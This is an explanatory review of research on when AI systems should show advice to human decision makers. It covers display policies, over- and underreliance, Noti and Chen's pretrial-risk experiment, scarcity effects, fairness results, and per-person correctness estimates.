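# When to show people AI advice: adapting assistance to the question and the user

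## Why not show the AI's advice on every question?

In AI-assisted decision making, a computer model suggests an answer and a person makes the decision. For example, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial may see a risk score, and a radiologist reading a chest X-ray may see a model's estimate of the chance of disease. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure people's use of AI advice, describes this as a judge-advisor arrangement, with the person as judge and the AI as advisor.

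AI systems usually show advice on every question. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, described this as the current practice in both applications and earlier experiments, and questioned it. Several research groups have instead built systems that follow a display policy, which is a rule that determines, for each question, whether and in what form the user sees AI help. The system might offer no help, a recommendation, or an explanation without a recommendation, for example. Timing also matters. In an advice-first design, the AI's answer appears with the question, while in an answer-first design, the person commits to an answer before seeing the AI's and may then revise it.

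### How advice helps and harms

Suppose a question has one correct answer, and the person chooses an answer before seeing the AI's. If both are right, there is nothing for the advice to correct, but it still takes time to read. If both are wrong, the advice can't correct the person's answer, and if the two wrong answers match, it may make the person more confident in the mistake.

Whether advice is worth having depends on the remaining two cases. When the person is wrong and the AI is right, switching to the AI's answer fixes the error. Rejecting the AI's advice when it is right is called underreliance. When the person is right and the AI is wrong, switching creates an error. Following the AI's advice when it is wrong is called overreliance.

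These definitions are hard to turn into measurements. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, researchers can't infer reliance from a case where the person's first answer already matched the AI's. When the advice comes first, there is no initial answer to compare, so researchers need another measure. *Adaptive interventions for both accuracy and time in AI-assisted human decision making* (Swaroop, Buçinca and Doshi-Velez, 2023) counts overreliance as the share of times a participant gave the same answer as the AI when that answer was wrong or second-best. This measure includes mistakes the participant would have made unaided, so overreliance rates from different studies often aren't comparable.

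Complementarity means that the person and the AI together do better than either does alone. To get there, people have to take the AI's answer mostly when only the AI is right, and keep their own mostly when only they are. If people always end with one of the two answers, the effect of showing advice is a subtraction:

change in accuracy = (share of questions where only the AI is right × how often people then switch) − (share where only the person is right × how often people then switch)

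A system that could tell these two kinds of question apart in advance could keep the corrections and avoid the damage. The amount of damage varies a lot. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with help from two AIs, bad advice misled teams in only 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer. That rate passed 10% when both AIs gave the same wrong answer. Teams more often missed out on helpful advice, at 3.9% of opportunities. Hiding advice would probably help teams like these very little.

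### What constant advice did in a pretrial experiment

The case for selective advice began with data on criminal defendants. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and showed them short profiles of real defendants. Participants estimated, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, how likely each defendant was to miss trial or get arrested again before it. Courts had released all of these defendants, so the researchers knew what had happened.

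In one condition of Green and Chen's experiment, 186 participants each judged 40 defendants in an answer-first design. For each defendant, they made a prediction, saw the algorithm's prediction, and then predicted again. Green and Chen scored each prediction as 1 minus the squared gap between the prediction and the outcome (1 if the defendant violated the release terms, 0 if not). Participants averaged 0.772 before seeing the algorithm's prediction and 0.782 after, while the algorithm alone scored 0.803. Showing the advice every time therefore helped on average, but it closed only about a third of the gap between participants' initial score and the algorithm's.

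Noti and Chen reanalyzed these data at the level of individual predictions. (Yiling Chen is an author of both papers.) In 66% of cases, the person's first prediction was at least as accurate as the algorithm's. In 36%, it was more accurate, but 32% of those more accurate predictions got worse after participants saw the algorithm's figure. So in about one in nine of all predictions (36% × 32%), a person who had initially beaten the algorithm became less accurate after seeing its advice.

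The gap between 66% and 36% consists of ties. Green and Chen rounded the algorithm's figures to the nearest ten, and two predictions of a yes-or-no outcome can tie only if they are the same number. So in about 30% of cases, the participant had already picked the algorithm's figure, and showing it added nothing except perhaps reassurance. In the remaining 34%, the algorithm was strictly better and its advice could have improved the answer.

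In these percentages, "more accurate" means closer to what happened, which depends heavily on luck. About 68% of the 300 defendants in the experiment kept their release terms. For every one of those who did, a participant who always answered ten points below the algorithm would count as strictly more accurate without any skill, yet that participant would score worse on average if the algorithm's figures were well calibrated. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) distinguishes outcome-graded reliance, which depends on whether the AI turned out to be right, from strategy-graded reliance, which depends on whether the AI was expected to do better than the person. Noti and Chen's 36% is outcome-graded, so it overstates how often any display policy could have identified beforehand that the algorithm's figure should be withheld.

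Participants in this experiment apparently could not have done the sorting themselves. Green and Chen found that people could not reliably judge their own accuracy or the algorithm's. In the answer-first condition, those who rated the algorithm as more accurate had tended to see it perform worse. The participants were laypeople, though, and judges may behave differently.

Experts also have trouble with constant advice. In *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, Krass (2025) interviewed Alex Moehring of Purdue University about an experiment in which more than 225 radiologists worked with an AI tool for reading X-rays. The tool alone outperformed about three quarters of them, but access to it didn't change their average accuracy. Radiologists improved when the AI was confident, especially that a case was negative, but did worse than they did without AI when it was uncertain. Moehring attributes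 this to radiologists giving the AI's estimate too little weight and treating it as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they had read.

### The pattern across many experiments

People working with AI typically do better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two would do alone. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled 420 papers on people working with generative AI. To combine experiments that used different measures, they used Hedges' g, the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of scores. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. They fell short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35, an estimate based on the 171 comparisons from experiments that also tested the AI by itself.

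AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction for this analysis, and humans checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. The direction of the result is more credible because *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), by the same authors, found it using conventional methods. That analysis covered 106 mostly older experiments, with little overlap between the two analyses, and found that combinations fell short of the better partner by 0.23.

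In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 paper, the person made the final decision after input from the AI. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of it. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI on different tasks. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. On classifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves, which is plausible, but their data don't test it.

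None of this shows that constant display causes the shortfall. The 2024 analysis found that explanations and confidence scores made no difference on average, but it did not compare selective with constant advice. The bird result is also evidence against selective advice as a general solution. People saw the AI's prediction on every bird and still achieved complementarity, presumably because they could tell when to ignore it.

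### Three rules for choosing when to show advice

"Show the advice when it helps" can mean at least three things, and researchers and readers often run them together:

1. The AI-accuracy rule: show advice where the AI is likely to be right.
2. The comparison rule: show advice where the AI is likelier to be right than the person.
3. The net-gain rule: show advice where seeing it raises the accuracy of the person's final answer by more than it costs.

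Swaroop and colleagues summarise Noti and Chen's system as showing recommendations on questions where the AI is "more likely to be right", which could mean more likely than on other questions or more likely than the person. Noti and Chen trained their system on the second comparison, labelling a past case "advise" when the algorithm's prediction had been more accurate than the person's.

In an invented example, half the questions are easy and half are hard. On the easy questions, the person gets 90% right and the AI gets 80%. On the hard ones, the person gets 50% right and the AI gets 75%. When the person sees an AI answer that differs from their own, they adopt it 60% of the time, whoever is right. This 60% is the person's reliance level, which *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation when it differs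 from the person's own.

With a fixed 60%, accuracy moves 60% of the way from the person's score to the AI's. It falls from 90% to 84% on easy questions and rises from 50% to 65% on hard ones.

| Arrangement (invented numbers) | Easy half | Hard half | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Advice on every question | 84% | 65% | 74.5% |
| Advice on hard questions only | 90% | 65% | 77.5% |
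| Advice on easy questions only | 84% | 50% | 67% |
| AI alone | 80% | 75% | 77.5% |

The AI is most accurate on the easy questions, so a designer who applies the AI-accuracy rule strictly will show advice only on those. Accuracy is then 67%, lower than with no advice. A looser version of the rule, showing advice wherever the AI is at least 70% likely to be right, results in advice on every question, easy or hard. Under the comparison rule, the designer shows advice only on the hard questions, and accuracy is 77.5%.

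The AI-accuracy rule does not always fail like this. The radiologists in Moehring's study improved when the AI was confident, so showing them only its confident readings might have worked well. The rule fails when the same questions are easy for both the person and the AI, because the AI is then most accurate where the person least needs help.

Even the best display policy in the table only ties with the AI working alone, so it does not reach complementarity. Deferral, in which the AI decides the hard questions alone and the person decides the easy ones, would score 82.5%. Displaying advice falls short because the person's reliance on it is fixed at 60%, which loses part of the AI's advantage on hard questions.

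When advice has little cost, the comparison rule and the net-gain rule agree in this example only because the person switches to wrong advice as readily as to right advice. The rules can disagree if the person can usually spot a bad suggestion. On the easy half, if the person and the AI make mistakes independently, only the AI is right on 8% of questions and only the person is right on 18%. Someone who switches to the AI's answer in 90% of the first group and 20% of the second gains 7.2 percentage points and loses 3.6, so accuracy rises from 90% to 93.6%. The comparison rule would never show this person the advice, because the AI is less accurate than the person on easy questions. The net-gain rule would show it unless its cost outweighed the 3.6-point gain.

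Showing advice also takes time, which can outweigh a small gain in accuracy. If the AI were right 52% of the time and the person 50%, the comparison rule would favour showing advice, but at 60% reliance accuracy would rise by only 1.2 percentage points. In small pilot studies by Swaroop and colleagues, seeing advice after a first answer added about 9 seconds to questions that took about 66 seconds unaided. Whether the gain is worth the extra time depends on the job.

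The rules also differ in how much information a system needs. The AI-accuracy rule needs only an estimate of the AI's reliability. The comparison rule needs a correctness likelihood for both the person and the AI, meaning the estimated probability that each is right on a given question. The net-gain rule also needs a forecast of how the person will react to the advice. Noti and Chen suspected that people who see advice on every question learn to discount it. If so, the 60% in the example would depend on how often the advice appears.

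## Can a classifier trained on past decisions tell when advice will help?

Noti and Chen built a system around the comparison rule and tested it on people. As in Green and Chen's answer-first condition, the person predicts first. A classifier then estimates whether the algorithm's figure is likely to be more accurate than the person's, and the person sees the figure only if the estimate is high enough. (A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new cases into categories, in this case "advise" and "don't advise".)

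### How the system works

The participant reads a short description of a defendant: age, gender, race, type of offence, prior arrests, prior convictions and any earlier failure to appear in court. They then predict the defendant's risk on the same scale as Green and Chen's participants. Green and Chen's risk algorithm predicts risk from the same description, minus race and gender. The classifier is a random forest that pools the outputs of 400 decision trees. Its inputs are the defendant's description, the algorithm's prediction and the participant's prediction. If the forest's output passes a cut-off, the participant sees the algorithm's prediction and may revise their own. Otherwise their first prediction stands.

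To train the forest, Noti and Chen used 6,250 predictions that people had made without advice in an earlier experiment by Green and Chen. In that experiment, 250 participants each judged 25 defendants drawn from a set of 500. Noti and Chen labeled each prediction 1, for "advise", if the algorithm had come closer to the outcome than the person, and 0 otherwise, including ties. A third (33.3%) were labeled 1.

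To enlarge the data, they then copied each defendant several times with the age shifted by up to three years, after checking that so small a change barely affects people's predictions. They also simulated extra predictions for each case by sampling from the distribution of real ones. This gave 81,058 training examples, based on only 500 real outcomes.

The forest outputs a number between 0 and 1. Noti and Chen set the cut-off at 0.42 because that level selects a third of the training examples for advice, the same share as in the labels. So the system can show advice even when the forest estimates that the chance of improvement is slightly below 50%.

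In Swaroop and colleagues' summary of the system, "more likely to be right" must mean more likely to be right than the person, because the correct label for the same figure about the same defendant can be 1 for one participant and 0 for another.

An invented case illustrates this and shows an oddity in the labels. Suppose a defendant's true risk is 30% and the algorithm's figure is also 30%. One participant says 50% and another says 10%, so both are 20 points off. But the labels depend on the outcome, which can only be 0% (the defendant keeps the release terms) or 100% (the defendant violates them). The algorithm's 30% is closer to the outcome than the first participant's 50% if the defendant keeps the terms, and the chance of that is 70%. It is closer than the second participant's 10% only if the defendant violates them, and the chance of that is 30%. A forest that has learned its labels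 perfectly will therefore show the figure to the first participant and hide it from the second, even though both need correcting equally.

About 30% of the defendants in the source data violated their terms. Advice to lower a prediction will therefore usually be labeled "advise", and advice to raise one usually won't be, except for defendants at high risk. This asymmetry follows from the labels alone and probably explains several of the results below.

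### The five conditions

Noti and Chen recruited 1,096 people on Mechanical Turk. Each judged 50 defendants, drawn from the same 300 that Green and Chen had used and new to the forest, for a total of 54,800 predictions. Participants earned $2 plus a bonus of up to $3 for accuracy. Noti and Chen assigned them at random to five conditions:

- No Advice: participants never saw the algorithm's figure.
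- Update: the figure appeared after every first prediction.
- Random: the figure appeared with a probability of 30%, but never when it matched the participant's own prediction.
- Learned: the random forest determined when the figure appeared.
- Omniscient: the figure appeared exactly when it was closer to the outcome than the participant's prediction. Only a system that already knows what happened can do this, so it serves as a ceiling.

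| Condition | Correct show-or-hide choices | Linear score | Quadratic score | Advice adopted exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Advice | 52.5% | 0.560 | 0.719 | – |
| Random | 58.4% | 0.578 | 0.755 | 68.3% |
| Update | 42.0% | 0.578 | 0.770 | 30.5% |
| Learned | 74.1% | 0.622 | 0.781 | 73.5% |
| Omniscient | 100% | 0.653 | 0.825 | 72.3% |
| Algorithm alone (Learned group's cases) | – | 0.603 | 0.801 | – |

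A "correct" choice means showing the figure when it was closer to the outcome than the participant's prediction, and hiding it otherwise. The forest made the correct choice 74.1% of the time, compared with 42.0% for constant advice and 58.4% for random advice, so a classifier trained on past decisions can do much better than either.

The comparison somewhat overstates the forest's advantage, because people's first predictions differed between conditions. In the Learned group, 62.5% of first predictions were at least as accurate as the algorithm's, so a system that never advised this group would have been correct 62.5% of the time. The forest was correct about 12 percentage points more often than that. It showed the algorithm's prediction in 37% of cases. About a third of the predictions it showed were no better than the participant's own, and it hid about a third of those that would have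 been better.

### Why the two scores disagree

Both scores are based on the error, the gap between the prediction and the outcome. The linear score is 1 minus the error. The quadratic score, which Green and Chen also used, is 1 minus the squared error. If a defendant keeps the release terms, a prediction of 30% gets a linear score of 0.70 and a quadratic score of 0.91. If the defendant violates them, the same prediction gets 0.30 and 0.51.

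In a group where 30% violate, someone who predicts 30% for everybody averages 0.58 on the linear score (0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30) and 0.79 on the quadratic score (0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51). Someone who predicts 0% for everybody averages 0.70 on both. Predicting the true risk therefore beats predicting no risk on the quadratic score but not on the linear one. Statisticians call a score that favours stating the true risk a proper scoring rule. Noti and Chen calculated the bonus from the quadratic score, so participants had a reason to report what they believed.

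The Learned group beat the Update group by 0.622 to 0.578 on the linear score. On the quadratic score the gap was smaller, 0.781 to 0.770, though Noti and Chen still report it as statistically significant. The labels may explain much of the difference between the two results. A forest trained on them tends to hide advice that would raise an overly low prediction, which usually helps the linear score and hurts the quadratic one. In the invented case, a participant who moves from 10% to the algorithm's 30% lowers their expected linear score from 0.66 to 0.58 but raises their expected quadratic score from 0.75 to 0.79.

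Whether people with selective advice outperformed the algorithm also depends on the score used. They did better on the linear score, 0.622 to 0.603, according to the results table in Noti and Chen's conference version, but worse on the quadratic score, 0.781 to 0.801. Noti and Chen describe the people and the algorithm as on par, and note that the algorithm was trained to optimise the quadratic score. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) cites the study as a report of complementarity, but only the linear score supports that, and it is the worse of the two measures for judging risk estimates.

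Some of these scores require little skill. Roughly two thirds of the 300 defendants kept their release terms, so predicting a 0% risk of violation for everyone would have given a linear score of about 0.67, higher than any group in the experiment, including Omniscient. Predicting 30% for everyone would have given a quadratic score of about 0.78, the same as the Learned group. But no constant answer does well on both scores, and Noti and Chen found a similar pattern on a measure of how well predictions rank violators above non-violators, where a constant answer does no better than chance. Participants were therefore telling defendants apart to some extent. Still, defendants' behaviour is hard to predict from seven facts, and there was little room for any display policy to make a difference.

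Much of the gap between Learned and Omniscient probably can't be closed by the larger datasets or better learning methods that Noti and Chen suggest. The Omniscient system used the outcome itself, and no amount of training data will reveal whether a particular defendant with a true risk of 30% is one of the 30%.

### Do people respond more to advice that is rare?

Participants followed selective advice much more often than constant advice. In the Update group, which always received advice, they adopted the algorithm's exact figure in 30.5% of the cases where it differed from theirs. In the three groups that received selective advice, they did so in about 70% of such cases. Noti and Chen also measured influence, which is the change in a person's prediction divided by the distance between their first prediction and the algorithm's. Someone who starts at 20%, sees 40% and settles on 30% has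 an influence of 0.5. Average influence was 0.32 in the Update group and 0.81 in the Learned group.

Multiplying influence by frequency gives a rough idea of why Learned came out ahead. The Learned group moved 81% of the way to the algorithm's figure on 37% of predictions, or about 30% overall, close to the Update group's 32%. The algorithm had about the same total influence in both groups, but in Learned it influenced better-chosen cases. The Random group moved 77% of the way on only about 25% of predictions, and its quadratic score was below Update's, so giving less advice is not enough by itself, even when people follow the advice they get.

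The strong response could have several causes. One may be the wording of the on-screen message, which warned participants in the Learned group that their current prediction was "likely to have high error" and advised them to improve it. But the wording can't explain the whole difference from the Update group, because the Random group got a neutral message with the algorithm's figure and still moved almost as far. Another possible cause is that all three groups with partial advice had to accept or edit the advice of an "algorithmic assistant", while the Update group just saw a figure and could leave their answer alone.

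To isolate the effect of frequency, Noti and Chen looked within the Random group, where chance gave some participants more advice than others. Participants who saw advice less often responded to it more strongly. Frequency had a correlation of -0.23 with adoption and -0.29 with influence. Noti and Chen call this the scarcity effect and conjecture that people get used to frequent advice and value rare advice more. The correlations are modest, and differences in frequency would account for less than a tenth of the variation between participants in either measure.

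How often people in the Random group saw advice also depended partly on their own predictions. The system gave no advice when a participant's prediction matched the algorithm's, so people who often agreed with the algorithm saw less advice. They may also have been more willing to follow it, which would produce a negative correlation between how often people saw advice and how often they followed it, even if scarcity had no effect. Noti and Chen point out that the trend in the Random group would be strong enough to explain the low response in Update if it continued up to 100% advice. That is a long extrapolation from a group that saw advice about a quarter of the time, and Noti and Chen acknowledge that their design doesn't isolate the cause.

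*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) tested for the same effect with logic puzzles in which participants choose medicine for sick aliens. Some of the 316 participants always saw the AI's recommendation with the puzzle. Others got a random mix of immediate advice, advice after a first answer, and no advice. Without time pressure, the mixed group answered faster with immediate advice than the group that always got it, and followed it more often when it was wrong. So making advice rarer can increase overreliance, which designers need to account for if their system sometimes shows advice at the wrong time. Under time pressure, the study found no significant scarcity effect.

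The most direct test so far makes the effect look less general. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) asked 455 online participants to make eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or dividing up investments. Participants answered each question before seeing the AI's response. In one group, the AI advised on every decision. In the other, it showed "No advice available" on two decisions chosen at random from the third to the sixth. Both groups received advice under the same rules on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the option the AI recommended. They had fixed the hypotheses and exclusion criteria before collecting the data.

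The result depended on how expert people thought they were. Among the 115 participants who rated their own financial skill highest, withholding some advice raised acceptance of later advice from 38.2% to 53.3%. Among the rest, acceptance fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, a drop that could be chance. The difference between the two groups' responses was statistically significant. Weighted by group size, the two changes roughly cancel out, so there was no scarcity effect on average. Participants' actual accuracy did not predict how withholding advice affected them.

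Wolczynski and colleagues also directly tested a scarcity explanation, that advice seems more credible when it is rare. If so, people who thought themselves expert should have become more confident in the AI's recommendations after it withheld some. The researchers found no sign of this. Instead, these people's acceptance held up under selective advice but fell over time under constant advice. On questions where their first answer was wrong, acceptance in the constant-advice group fell from 56.7% to 41.4%. This is close to the other half of Noti and Chen's conjecture, that people get used to frequent advice and discount it.

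Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the decline to the effort of weighing one recommendation after another. Self-rated experts reported less mental burden when the AI withheld some advice (2.14 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). But in the statistical model, reduced burden accounted for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points by which their acceptance differed, so most of the effect remains unexplained. The test also relied on only two final decisions per person, after a session of about fifteen minutes.

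In this experiment, the AI gave only good advice and withheld it at random. Both choices help isolate people's reactions, but the first also means that nobody in the study could follow bad advice, which is the danger that Swaroop and colleagues' result points to.

### What participants learned from the algorithm

Noti and Chen's participants changed their first predictions even though they never found out what the defendants had done and their only feedback was the algorithm's advice. The share of first predictions that were at least as accurate as the algorithm's was 52.5% in the No Advice group, 56.8% in Random, 58.0% in Update, 60.6% in Omniscient and 62.5% in Learned. This share rose significantly between the first and second halves of the session only in Learned and Omniscient. As it rose, the system advised less often, a pattern Noti and Chen compare to training wheels.

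*AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) points out that experiments on AI advice typically leave out this kind of learning. Because of such learning, part of the Learned group's advantage may have come from better first predictions rather than from well-timed advice. Better first predictions may also account for part of the forest's 74.1%.

How much participants learned about defendants is less clear. "At least as accurate as the algorithm" includes ties, so participants can raise this share by copying the algorithm's usual figures. They can also raise it by predicting slightly below the algorithm, since most defendants keep their release terms. The improvement was weaker when measured against actual outcomes. First predictions in Learned and Omniscient beat those in No Advice on both scores, but both scores rose steadily over the session only in Omniscient. The Omniscient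 system's advice revealed outcomes, because whenever it advised a higher figure, the defendant had violated the release terms.

The first predictions of people who saw the algorithm's figure every time also began to resemble the algorithm's. Noti and Chen measured how far the distribution of first predictions was from that of the algorithm's figures using Kullback-Leibler divergence, where 0 means the two are identical. The divergence was 0.92 in No Advice, 0.47 in Learned and 0.32 in Update.

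Predictions of 0% are the clearest example. The algorithm never made one, because the quadratic score heavily penalizes a single violation after such a prediction. People predicted 0% in 10.5% of cases without advice and 11.0% in the Learned group, but in only 2.2% in the Update group.

Noti and Chen interpret this as the loss of a human strength, because people were more accurate than usual when they predicted 0%. But this compares easy cases with average ones. When they compared people's 0% predictions with the algorithm's figures for the same defendants, which did better depended on the score. Constant advice did make people's predictions more like the algorithm's, which matters for complementarity because a person and an algorithm that make the same mistakes can't correct each other. It is still unclear whether the habit people lost was valuable.

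### Fewer false alarms, more missed violations

For this analysis, Noti and Chen counted any prediction above 30% as "high risk". The false-positive rate is the percentage of defendants rated high risk among those who kept their release terms, and the false-negative rate is the percentage rated low risk among those who violated them. With constant advice, the false-positive rate was 38.0% and the false-negative rate 41.8%. In the Learned group, where the forest determined when to show advice, the false-positive rate was lower, at 22.9%, but the false-negative rate was higher, at 51.4%.

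One would expect this from the labels, which reward a system for passing on advice to lower a prediction and for holding back most advice to raise one. In a courtroom, predicting too much risk could keep someone in jail who would have caused no trouble, and predicting too little could release someone who then commits a crime. A court might well accept more of one error to get fewer of the other, but it would presumably want to choose how many more. In Noti and Chen's system, that balance is a by-product of counting which prediction came closer. A designer could change it by giving some training examples more weight than others.

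The shift affected Black and white defendants differently:

| | False positives, Black | False positives, white | False negatives, Black | False negatives, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update | 45.6% | 29.7% | 38.6% | 51.3% |
| Learned | 31.9% | 13.2% | 49.8% | 54.8% |

Both groups of defendants got fewer false positives. The gap in their false positives grew from about 16 to 19 points, which was not statistically significant, while the gap in false negatives shrank significantly, from about 13 points to 5. Noti and Chen combine the two gaps into one figure, weighted by how many defendants kept or violated their terms. A higher figure means harsher treatment of Black defendants. It was nearly the same in Update (0.152) and Learned (0.145). The algorithm on its own had the highest figure, although it had no access to race. The No Advice group had the lowest, 0.094, so by this measure people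 treated the two groups of defendants more equally without advice than with either kind.

Selective advice removed one kind of bias. In the Update group, when the algorithm's figure was higher than the participant's, participants moved further toward it for Black defendants (an influence of 0.35) than for white ones (0.27). This difference disappeared in the Learned and Omniscient groups, where people followed most of the advice they saw.

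### How far the result reaches

The participants were crowdworkers judging strangers from a few facts on a screen, and Noti and Chen call for tests with judges and clinicians. The self-rated experts in the finance experiment are one reason to run such tests, since people who trust their own judgment may respond differently to withheld advice. Professionals also see information that isn't in the data. A judge hears the lawyers, and a classifier that receives only the judge's first estimate can't distinguish a judge who has information the algorithm lacks from one who has misjudged the case.

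The data cover only defendants whom courts released, because nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have followed the release terms. A judge would have to use the system on all defendants, including the kinds of people least represented in the data.

Noti and Chen's forest also treats all users alike. It receives one prediction and no information about the person's record, confidence or habits. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) adapts selective advice to the individual with a system called TeamRules, which follows a version of the net-gain rule. TeamRules estimates whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right, and how likely that person is to accept the advice, given their confidence and the AI's. It also applies a penalty for every disagreement the person has to think through.

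For a yes-or-no decision on which the person and the AI disagree, and where both kinds of error are equally costly, this comes down to a short formula. The system should show its advice if

chance of acceptance × (chance the AI is right − chance the person is right) > cost of a disagreement

Suppose the AI has a 70% chance of being right, so the person has a 30% chance, and each disagreement counts as a tenth of a wrong decision, or 0.1. If the person accepts such advice half the time, the left side is 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.2, and the advice is worth showing. If the person accepts it only a fifth of the time, the left side is 0.08, and the system should not show the advice, even though the AI is much more likely to be right. Under Noti and Chen's rule, the system would show the advice in both cases.

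Wolczynski and colleagues tested TeamRules on data about heart disease, loan applications and staff departures, but the people making the decisions were simulated. In one heart disease simulation, the person was right 83% of the time and an ordinary AI model 78%. Showing the person that model's advice on every case made decisions worse, even when disagreements carried no penalty. TeamRules either improved the decisions or gave no advice. In another heart disease simulation, an overconfident doctor diagnosed 90% of men correctly but only 60% of women. TeamRules corrected more of this doctor's mistakes than the ordinary model did, with fewer interruptions, because it mainly offered advice that was accurate and confident enough for the doctor to accept.

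How real people would respond is uncertain, partly because of the scarcity effect. TeamRules estimates a person's acceptance habits from their reactions to an ordinary AI model during a trial period. Once the system starts withholding advice, those habits may change, for better or worse depending on the person. Wolczynski and colleagues examined what happens when the estimates of acceptance are wrong, but a simulation can include only the changes its designers think of.

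With both TeamRules and Noti and Chen's forest, the person also has to answer every question before the system can determine whether to advise. In the pretrial experiment this added little time. The Learned group finished in 19.9 minutes on average, about the same as the group without advice (20.1) and faster than the Update group (23.3), because it usually had no advice to read. But under this kind of policy people still have to work out a first answer, even on questions where they are mostly guessing and the AI is nearly always right.

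## Can the system predict who will be right before the person answers?

Noti and Chen's forest chooses whether to help after the person has given their own answer. A system that puts the AI's answer next to the question has to choose earlier, so it must estimate from the person's past decisions how well they are likely to do.

Predicting who will be right is harder before the person answers, because their answer provides a lot of information. On a yes-or-no question, it shows whether the person and the AI disagree, and if they do, exactly one of them is right. Without the answer, the system has to predict what the person would say as well as what is true.

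In a small study, Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, found no statistical relationship between participants' stated confidence and their accuracy. They built a model of each person's decisions instead of relying on stated confidence.

### From twenty decisions to a correctness likelihood

Ma and colleagues used a task in which people guessed whether someone in the US earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw five facts about the person: age, years of education, occupation, marital status and weekly working hours. The AI was a logistic regression, a simple statistical model. Its confidence was well calibrated, so about 60% of the answers it gave with 60% confidence were right.

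The system estimates the person's correctness likelihood in four steps:

1. The person answers 20 questions without help.
2. A program fits a decision tree to these answers. The tree is a branching series of tests on the five facts, and each branch ends in a prediction of what the person would say.
3. The system converts the tree into if-then rules, and the person can add, delete or change rules until the set matches how they think they decide.
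4. For a new question, the system finds the ten most similar cases in the AI's training data, where it has the true incomes. It applies the person's rules to those ten cases and counts how many the rules get right.

Ma and colleagues chose editable rules after trying two interfaces on 20 people at a university. Seven of the ten who edited a decision tree directly said a tree couldn't represent how they decided. One of them sometimes started from age and sometimes from education, but a tree always starts from the same test.

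The count in step 4 gives closer cases more weight:

person's correctness likelihood = average over the ten cases of [w × (1 if the rules are right, 0 if wrong) + (1 − w) × 0.5], where w = 2 ÷ (2 + distance)

A case identical to the new question has a distance of 0, so w is 1 and the case counts fully. A very distant case has a w near 0 and counts as about 0.5, the same as a coin toss. If all ten cases are at a distance of 0.5, w is 0.8, so each case the rules get right counts as 0.9 in the average and each one they get wrong counts as 0.1. If the rules get eight right, the estimate is 74% rather than 80%.

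The system applies the comparison rule in advance by comparing this estimate with the AI's confidence. The formula slightly favours the AI because it pulls a person's good record towards 50% but doesn't adjust the AI's confidence. In the example, the system would choose an AI with 75% confidence over a person whose rules were right on 80% of similar cases.

Ma and colleagues tested the estimates on 30 online participants, who edited their rules and then answered 20 more questions without help. The unedited tree correctly predicted 77.5% of these answers and the edited rules 80.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. So editing may add little to the model's accuracy, though it might make people more willing to accept the model.

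People with higher average estimates tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.48). This shows that the method can distinguish stronger participants from weaker ones, but a display policy has to predict which questions the same participant will get right. A second test addressed this by using only questions where only the person or only the AI was right. The method picked the right one 76.4% of the time, compared with 66.7% for the usual approach of trusting the AI whenever its confidence exceeds 70%.

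### Three ways to use the comparison

In the main experiment, Ma and colleagues analysed data from 289 online participants, all US residents with at least a bachelor's degree, in five groups of 56 to 59. Everyone answered 20 questions alone, edited their rules and then answered 20 more, so the rule editing can't explain differences between the groups. The AI was right on 70% of these questions, a rate Ma and colleagues chose to match people's unaided accuracy in a pilot.

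| Group | When the person's estimate is higher | When the AI's estimate is higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Only | No help | No help | 72.1% |
| AI Confidence | Recommendation with the AI's confidence | Same | 72.0% |
| Direct Display | Recommendation with both estimates | Same | 75.8% |
| Adaptive Workflow | Answer-first | Advice-first | 76.7% |
| Adaptive Recommendation | Explanation without a recommendation | Recommendation with an explanation | 75.4% |

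All three groups that used the comparison scored higher on average than people alone and the AI alone, so they reached complementarity. The margins were small, though, and the best group got only about one more question right out of 20 than Human Only. Only Adaptive Workflow's advantage over AI Confidence was statistically significant (p = .027, versus p = .078 for each of the other two).

The gains came from less overreliance. When the AI was wrong, the Adaptive Workflow and Adaptive Recommendation groups agreed with it significantly less often than the AI Confidence group did. When the AI was right, agreement didn't differ significantly, so there is no evidence that the comparison reduced underreliance.

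There was also little to gain from a better interface on this task. Participants in the Human Only group correctly answered about 80% of the questions that the AI got right. Combined with their overall score, this implies that only the AI was right on about 14% of questions and only the person on about 16%, so the choice between them mattered on about six questions in 20. If everyone had always followed the estimates, and the estimates had still picked the right side 76.4% of the time, accuracy would have been about 79%. The three groups came within two to four points of that. Better estimates, or an AI that makes different mistakes from people, could have added more.

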